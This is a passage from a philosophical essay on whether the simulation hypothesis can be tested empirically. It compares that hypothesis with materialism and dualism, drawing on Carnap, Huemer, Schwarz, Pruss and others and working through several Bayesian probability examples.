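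The apparent conflict with Aaronson's claim that simulated universes must be smaller comes from different assumptions about memory. Kleene's theorem applies to ideal computers with unlimited memory. If our universe can hold only a fixed number of bits, as Vazza's limit implies for the part we can see, a computer inside it can't store a complete description of every state the whole universe might be in. Self-simulation therefore requires a universe where computers can keep adding memory.

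Wolpert also derives some impossibility results from Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can examine a program's text and decide a non-trivial question about what it computes. Simulators could not have a method for reliably determining whether any given program would ever output a particular word, so they might have to run the program to find out. The framework makes no experimental predictions, but it removes one argument against simulation, that computing power must shrink at each level of a chain of simulated worlds.

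### Which simulations an experiment could rule out

A few other proposals depend on assumptions that are even harder to check. *Universe creation on a computer* describes a test based on the average density of the universe. In the simplest models, space is finite if the density is above a critical value and infinite otherwise. A digital computer with finite memory could not store every detail of an infinite universe, so a low density would count against the hypothesis that such a computer represents our universe exactly and completely. It would not count against a simulation of only the part of the universe we can observe.

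*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) suggests simulating a universe to see whether intelligent life appears in it and wants to build simulations of its own. If such life showed no interest, this would be some evidence that simulations are rare and that we are not in one, though the paper describes the possible outcomes as inconclusive. The experiment would mostly tell us what kinds of creature evolve under our physics, which bears on Bostrom's count of simulations but would not reveal anything odd about our own world.

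Bostrom doubts that any experiment of this sort would work, because advanced simulators could fake the readings on our instruments. He also thinks we probably should not run one that could work. He cites the philosopher Preston Greene, who argued in 2020 that simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop would lose interest in a simulated civilization that discovered it was simulated, and might switch it off. This danger exists only if the simulators let the experiment succeed, and simulators who want us to remain ignorant would have a strong reason to make it fail.

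The more simulations a test could have detected, the more a negative result should lower the probability of simulation. Suppose someone gives simulation a probability of 20% and thinks that one simulation in a hundred would use a lattice coarse enough to leave a pattern in cosmic rays. If a thorough survey finds no pattern, the probability falls to 19.8%. Vazza's calculation can exclude more simulations, including some with no detectable flaws, but only if the simulators share our physics and compute everything whether or not anyone observes it.

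None of these tests can count against the idea of a perfect simulation itself, because such a simulation has no detectable flaws and may run on any physics. If physicists found a cubic pattern caused by a simulator's shortcut, they would have shown that we live in an imperfect simulation rather than a perfect one.

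## Whether materialism and simulation are equally untestable

No test can count against a perfect simulation, and no brain scan can distinguish materialism from a dualism on which brains obey ordinary physics. Someone might conclude that the two theses are in the same position, and that people who dismiss the simulation hypothesis as untestable should say the same of materialism. This is the parity argument:

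1. A perfect simulation gives every observation the same probability as an unsimulated world with the same physics.
2. Materialism gives every observation the same probability as a dualism on which experience accompanies brain events by law and never disturbs them.
3. If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, no observation can test one against the other.
4. Therefore materialism and the simulation hypothesis are equally untestable.

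The first premise is true almost by definition. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* supports it with a formal model of a computer that simulates a smaller machine and updates it only at certain steps. The simulated machine can't determine how many steps pass between updates, because it can read only the updated states. It also can't detect approximations in the simulation if the errors are smaller than the uncertainty in its measurements.

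But this premise covers only perfect simulations. The claim that we live in a simulation also covers simulations with coarse grids and those whose programmers reveal themselves. Bostrom points out that a window could pop up telling you that you live in a simulation and inviting you to click for more information. He calls the hypothesis empirically testable because some possible observations would raise or lower its probability.

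The second premise is less secure, since nobody defines dualism as undetectable. It does not apply to interactionists, who expect brains to depart from the known physical laws. Even for dualists who accept that physical events have only physical causes, the premise clearly holds only if evidence must be something other people can check. Some people may count their own pain as evidence, or the fact that pain tends to accompany harm, which impressed William James. They may think this evidence is more probable on one view than on the other.

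The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, but it concerns a pair of hypotheses rather than either one alone. A Newtonian universe at rest is empirically equivalent to the same universe in steady motion, yet astronomers could still test Newton's laws, and they found that Mercury's orbit does not quite obey them. The premises therefore establish only that materialism and one version of the simulation hypothesis each have an empirically equivalent rival. It doesn't follow that either thesis is untestable, let alone that both are equally untestable.

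### The word "equally"

One way to compare the two disputes is by how much experiments could settle in each. Suppose someone gives dualism a probability of 40%, half of it for interactionism, and gives simulation 20%, a twentieth of it for simulations with flaws we could detect. Thorough experiments that ruled out interactionism would lower dualism from 40% to 25%, while equally thorough experiments that ruled out every detectable flaw would lower simulation only from 20% to 19.2%. Other people will divide the probabilities differently, but it would be a coincidence if experiments could settle the same amount in both disputes.

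Materialism and simulation also differ in whether strong evidence could be found for or against them. In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers imagines simulators who show him the source code of the world and let him move mountains by pressing buttons. That would be excellent evidence for a simulation, but no observation could be strong evidence against all simulations. There could be strong evidence against materialism, such as psychokinesis or patients who could name hidden pictures after a cardiac arrest. But no success in neuroscience will raise materialism's odds against a dualism that predicts the same success.

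The two hypotheses also differ in who could find out whether they are true. The inhabitants of a perfect simulation can't tell that they are simulated, but the programmers can see the computer. Nobody seems to be in a similar position to check whether pains are physical states. A programmer who read every bit of our simulated brains would still not learn whether our pains are states of those brains or only accompany those states by a law of nature.

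### Carnap's geographers

Logical positivists thought that some philosophical disputes had no factual content. In *The Meaning Criterion* (first published in German in 1928), Carnap says that a statement has factual content only if we can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" passes, because we could go and look. So does the claim that there is a shade of red that causes terror when seen. Nobody knows how to find such a shade, but we can describe what seeing it would be like. "Jupiter is sitting in this cloud" fails if the speaker adds that no perception, of the cloud or of anything else, could ever reveal him.

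Carnap then imagines two geographers who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists. One is a realist about the external world and the other is an idealist, who thinks that only perceptions and other conscious processes are real. They will agree on whether the mountain is there and on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is real and the idealist denies it. Neither can propose an experiment to settle this, so Carnap concludes that both theses are meaningless rather than false.

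A positivist could say the same about a physicist who believes in a perfect simulation and one who doesn't, or about a materialist and a dualist who agree on every brain scan. This would be the strongest kind of parity, since neither dispute would have an answer. Carnap came close to saying it about the second pair. He held that "A is joyful" has the same theoretical content as a statement about A's expressions, words and likely reactions. In his view, a speaker who seems to mean something more is only calling up their own feeling of joy, which no fact could connect with A's behaviour. This is hard to accept, because a doctor who wonders whether a paralysed patient is in pain does not seem to be wondering about the patient's behaviour, and the patient would certainly say there is a fact of the matter.

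The criterion has other problems. *Elimination of Metaphysics* objects that the principles positivists used against metaphysics are catastrophic for positivism itself. One well-known difficulty is that no experience seems to support the claim that a statement is meaningful only if experience could support it. Carnap also became more permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes the principle of tolerance he adopted in a later book, where a language is a set of rules for forming sentences and drawing inferences. If we are free to choose such rules, then whether to call pain a brain state or something that accompanies one might be a choice between languages, which people could make for convenience.

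Aaronson reports that at a conference in 2024, Chalmers argued that the simulation hypothesis is meaningful even if it has no consequences for what we will observe. If we were running a simulation, we could truly say that the people in it were simulated, whether or not they could ever tell. If that statement is meaningful when we make it about them, it should also be meaningful when our own simulators make it about us. Aaronson answered that he would call such a question at most "pre-meaningful", meaning that he would listen to an argument that it has a meaning but would need to hear one. A commenter on his post asked in what sense a world would be a simulation, and not just another part of reality, if its makers could never interfere with it.

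I think most readers will find Chalmers's argument stronger, because the computer would exist whether or not anyone used it to interfere.

Even Carnap's criterion seems to allow for the simulation hypothesis, since it requires only a conceivable experience, and we can conceive of what the simulators would see. It is much harder to describe an experience that would support the view that pain is a brain state over the view that the two are connected by a law. The dispute between materialists and closed-physics dualists is therefore closer to the geographers' dispute than the simulation dispute is.

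### Hossenfelder's charge

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2021) calls the simulation hypothesis pseudoscience, mainly because its believers don't explain how a simulation would work, rather than because nobody can test it. Nobody knows how to reproduce general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics exactly with a computer algorithm. Approximations usually break the symmetries of Einstein's theories, and physicists who have looked for signs of broken symmetries have found none. She thinks people who accept the hypothesis anyway are relying on faith, like religious believers who accept that Jesus healed the blind and don't ask how.

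She is also unconvinced by the idea that simulators fill in details only when someone looks. Climate models can't resolve anything smaller than about 10 kilometres, but climate scientists can't ignore what happens at smaller scales, because it affects the larger ones. They have to approximate it, and they get this roughly right only because they can check their models against the real climate. Simulators would have no such observations to check against.

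This is a fair objection to the claim that a convincing simulation would be easy, but it does not show that the hypothesis is untestable. If approximations leave traces that physicists can look for, many versions are testable and have done badly in tests. Simulators might also have a different physics and much better computers, in which case we can infer little about what they can do from our ignorance of their methods. Hossenfelder herself says that the hypothesis might be true.

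Her standard is also a problem for materialists. She accepts that consciousness could be simulated because, for all we know, it is a property of systems that process a lot of information. But no one can explain how processing information produces experience. If a claim is unscientific when nobody can say how it works, then materialism about experience is unscientific too, at least for now.

### Huemer on brains in vats

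Even if observation can't separate two hypotheses, one may be much less probable to begin with. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, applies this idea to the hypothesis that he is a brain in a vat whose experiences scientists produce with a computer. He argues that this hypothesis predicts almost nothing, because the scientists could have given the brain any experiences at all. He is responding to the view, which people often express, that it predicts exactly what we experience.

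Most possible experiences would make no sense. Huemer had a computer make 200 pictures, each with a million randomly coloured pixels, and all of them looked like static. He argues that even scientists who chose experiences deliberately might want to produce pleasure, art, comedy or just the sensation of purple, and that few would choose a bland life in the early twenty-first century. The scientists would also need a computer with no noticeable delays and a gigantic program with no noticeable bugs.

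The sceptic can narrow the hypothesis by adding that the scientists do want to copy an ordinary life and do it flawlessly. In Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, the answer is that there is "no free lunch", because the addition lowers the prior probability by at least as much as it raises the likelihood. Suppose that the real world and the vat start out equally probable, that ordinary, orderly experience has a 50% chance in a real world, and that only one vat in a thousand would provide it:

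| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of our experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Vat, with any program | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Vat, with a flawless copy of ordinary life | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The odds are 500 to 1 in favour of the real world over either the broad or the narrow version of the vat hypothesis. The narrow version predicts our experience perfectly, but it has only a thousandth of the broad version's prior probability.

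The figure of one in a thousand depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and there is a notorious problem about how to do that. Suppose we know only that someone drove 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally probable, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds are equally probable, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because the speed explains the duration. For the vat hypothesis, he considers two ways of dividing the possibilities, by sequences of experience and by the scientists' aims and abilities, and argues that orderly experience is improbable on both.

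Huemer's argument works well against a lone brain in a vat, but less well against Bostrom's simulation argument. Simulators interested in history would have a reason to copy ordinary lives, and there might be a great many simulators. If only one simulated life in a thousand is as orderly as ours, but there are a million simulated lives for every unsimulated one, orderly simulated lives still outnumber unsimulated lives by 1,000 to 1. A critic has to dispute these numbers or deny that they should determine how probable we think it is that we are simulated.

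### Schwarz and the 25%

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that pure simulations are improbable before we look at any evidence, and that the evidence makes them even less probable.

Schwarz argues for giving simulation a low prior by comparing it to other strange possibilities. Everything we have observed is compatible with the world turning into plum jam tomorrow. Nobody should take this seriously, so we have to give such worlds a tiny prior probability, however many of them there are. Schwarz treats radical illusions the same way, such as the possibility that he seems to be typing in a café but is really Napoleon on a battlefield. Chalmers would object that simulated people are not under an illusion, since their tables are real. Schwarz doubts this, but says that even if it is true, a simulation has a hidden layer of reality that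 we have no more reason to believe in than a café full of undetectable angels. He admits that this begs the question against people who believe in simulations.

His second point, which resembles Huemer's, is that most programs that generate experiences would generate poorer and more chaotic ones than ours. We can't assume that the simulators want something better, because we know nothing about their aims, and the computer might even have formed by chance.

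Schwarz also argues that the simulation argument undermines itself. Let T stand for what our science says about computers and brains, and S for the hypothesis that I am simulated. The rules of probability imply:

P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) / P(S | T) ≤ P(T | S) / P(S | T)

If science is unreliable in a simulation, P(T | S) is low, say 1%. If T would make it 90% probable that I am simulated, then P(T) is at most about 1.1%. So I can't be confident in the science and also conclude from it that I am simulated. Schwarz compares this with an argument about Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from scattered matter, complete with false memories. Some physical theories imply that a great many of these brains have experiences like ours. He thinks we should keep the physics and reject the principle that we are equally likely to be any of the beings who share our experiences. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller,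 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a theory of what each observer should expect to experience next. On this theory, even a vast number of Boltzmann brains would give me no reason to bet that I am one.

The charge of self-undermining is weaker against Chalmers than against people who think a simulation would deceive us. Schwarz concedes that if simulated tables are real, simulated scientists may be right about what exists and wrong only in concluding that nothing else does. P(T | S) then need not be low, and he grants that believing in a simulation on empirical grounds may be perfectly coherent. He simply doesn't find it plausible. (Birch's objection, that simulated scientists have learned about the wrong computers, is a separate one and still applies.)

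The remaining disagreement is about priors. Suppose I start with a 0.1% probability of being simulated and then learn that conscious simulations are possible under our physics. If this was certain to be true in a simulation and 50% likely otherwise, my odds of being simulated double and the probability rises to 0.2%. Learning more about computers in this way can't raise it to Chalmers's figure of "at least 25 percent or so". For that, I would also need to accept that if most people with experiences like mine are simulated, I probably am too, which Schwarz rejects.

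Other published figures vary just as widely. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites Bostrom as putting the probability that we live in a simulation at about 20% in 2005, while Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* puts it at 0.1% to 1%. According to Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, the astronomer David Kipping gave the physical and simulation hypotheses equal priors and arrived at roughly even odds. Bostrom objected that one could just as well assign equal probability to the three alternatives in his own argument, which would give simulation a one-third chance. Godfrey-Smith remarks that 25% is high enough to affect practical decisions, such as whether to give money to protect places you are sure you will never visit.

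### Priors from program length

Computer scientists have a way to set priors that seems to depend less on what people find far-fetched. It gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the shortest computer program that expresses it. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, applies this approach to questions that include the simulation argument. The program has to generate the history of the universe and then find a particular observer in it and extract that observer's state of mind. If the laws take L bits and finding the observer takes O bits, the prior is:

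P = 2^−(L + O)

Every extra bit halves the probability. Without the second part, a very short program that generated every possible universe would be more probable than any real theory, although observers could not use it to predict what they will see.

Locating a simulated observer requires a program that generates the base world, finds the computer in it and decodes the person from the computer's memory. If this program is 10 bits longer than one that finds an ordinary brain in an ordinary world, the odds against simulation are 1,024 to 1. But nobody knows whether it is longer. The base world might have simpler laws than ours, and a person might be easier to find in a neatly organized computer memory than in a brain.

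The length also depends on the programming language. If the simulation's program is 10 bits longer in one language and 10 bits shorter in another, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against simulation in the first language and 1,024 to 1 in favour in the second. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program for a given output, and Leuenberger says efficient approximations would require a new line of research. For now, the approach makes the dispute about priors more precise but doesn't settle it.

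Program length is even less help in assessing materialism. A materialist and a closed-physics dualist both need a program for the physics and a rule that maps brain states to experiences. They disagree about whether the rule lists identities or laws, but both can use the same code, so its length can't favour either view.

### Does simplicity favour materialism?

Most people who reject the simulation hypothesis rely on a less formal idea of simplicity. *Can we know if we're in a simulation?* (2022) argues that a world like ours is a simpler hypothesis than the same world running on a computer in another world, and notes that Bertrand Russell made a similar argument. Chalmers answers that this argument carries less weight if we have reason to believe that there are many perfect simulations. He is right, but without such a reason, the outer world explains nothing we observe that the inner world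 does not already explain.

Materialists make a similar argument against dualism, which adds something non-physical to a physical world that seems to work without it. The two arguments differ because dualists make this addition to account for experience, which they think the physical account leaves out. Barta, following Chalmers, suggests that dualism may for this reason be the least unsatisfactory explanation. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory to another only if both account for the data, and the hard problem raises the question of whether materialism does.

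Suppose someone gives materialism odds of 9 to 1 over dualism because it is simpler. If they think physical processes alone had only a 10% chance of giving rise to experience, while dualism guarantees it, the fact that they are conscious brings the odds to 9 to 10, and materialism falls from 90% to 47%. A functionalist who starts with the same odds stays at 90%, because they think the right physical processes also guarantee experience. The two disagree about whether anything is left to explain once we know what the brain does.

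Dualism's flexibility also counts against it, for the reason Huemer gives. The bare claim that some laws connect brains to experience is compatible with almost any pairing, including one in which burns feel delightful. If dualists specify laws that produce the pairings we find, they lower their theory's prior probability. An identity theorist who accepts the explanatory gap has the same problem. Materialism has a clear advantage only if, as functionalists think, the causal role of pain explains how it feels. Otherwise the materialist posits one fewer kind of thing than the dualist but needs just as many unexplained connections.

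### Pruss's argument against materialism

Evidence about one of the two theses might bear on the other, though the parity argument treats them separately. Pruss (2017) argues in *Are we in a computer simulation?* that if we are not simulated, that is evidence against materialism. He says the best materialist theory of mind is functionalism, on which a simulated brain can probably think. If simulated brains can think, most thinkers are probably simulated. But most simulations would be crude and limited, and our world is vast and finely detailed, so we are probably not in one. Materialism therefore leads us to expect that we are simulated, which doesn't seem to be the case.

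Suppose there is an 80% chance that simulated people can be conscious if materialism is true, and a 40% chance if dualism is true. Suppose also that if they can be conscious, there is an even chance that nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. The probability that I am not simulated is then about 60% if materialism is true and 80% if dualism is true. If I started with even odds between the two and somehow became certain that I was not simulated, the probability of materialism would fall from 50% to 43%.

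In the comments on Pruss's post, Walter Van den Acker objected that only a high-quality simulation could produce thought, and that such simulations would be rare. Pruss replied that people with badly damaged brains can still think, so a crude simulation should be enough, and functionalists should therefore expect to find themselves in a crude world. Another commenter suggested that most intelligent beings might be like rational dolphins, who would never build computers. Pruss's argument also needs the principle that Schwarz rejects, since a large number of simulated thinkers doesn't make it probable that I am one of them unless I treat myself as a random thinker.

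The philosopher Brian Cutter replied that a dualist can also believe that simulated people are conscious, as Chalmers does. If this kind of dualism is as probable given dualism as functionalism is given materialism, both figures in the example are 80%, and learning that I am not simulated does not change the odds. Cutter saw no reason why a dualist should be more inclined than a materialist to tie experience to biology. He added that functionalists usually define pain by physical causes and effects, such as pinpricks and groans, and that a simulation may contain no real ones.

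Pruss answered that someone who had lived entirely in the Matrix could surely still think, though many of their thoughts would be about the computer's memory. He also suggested that God, if there is one, might exempt simulations from a law connecting function to experience, but could not break a necessary connection of the kind functionalists believe in. Even so, he concluded only that the argument supports stronger versions of dualism. It also supports some versions of materialism. Someone who thinks that pain is the firing of C-fibres does not expect simulated people to feel pain, and so has no more reason than a believer in souls to be surprised at not being simulated.
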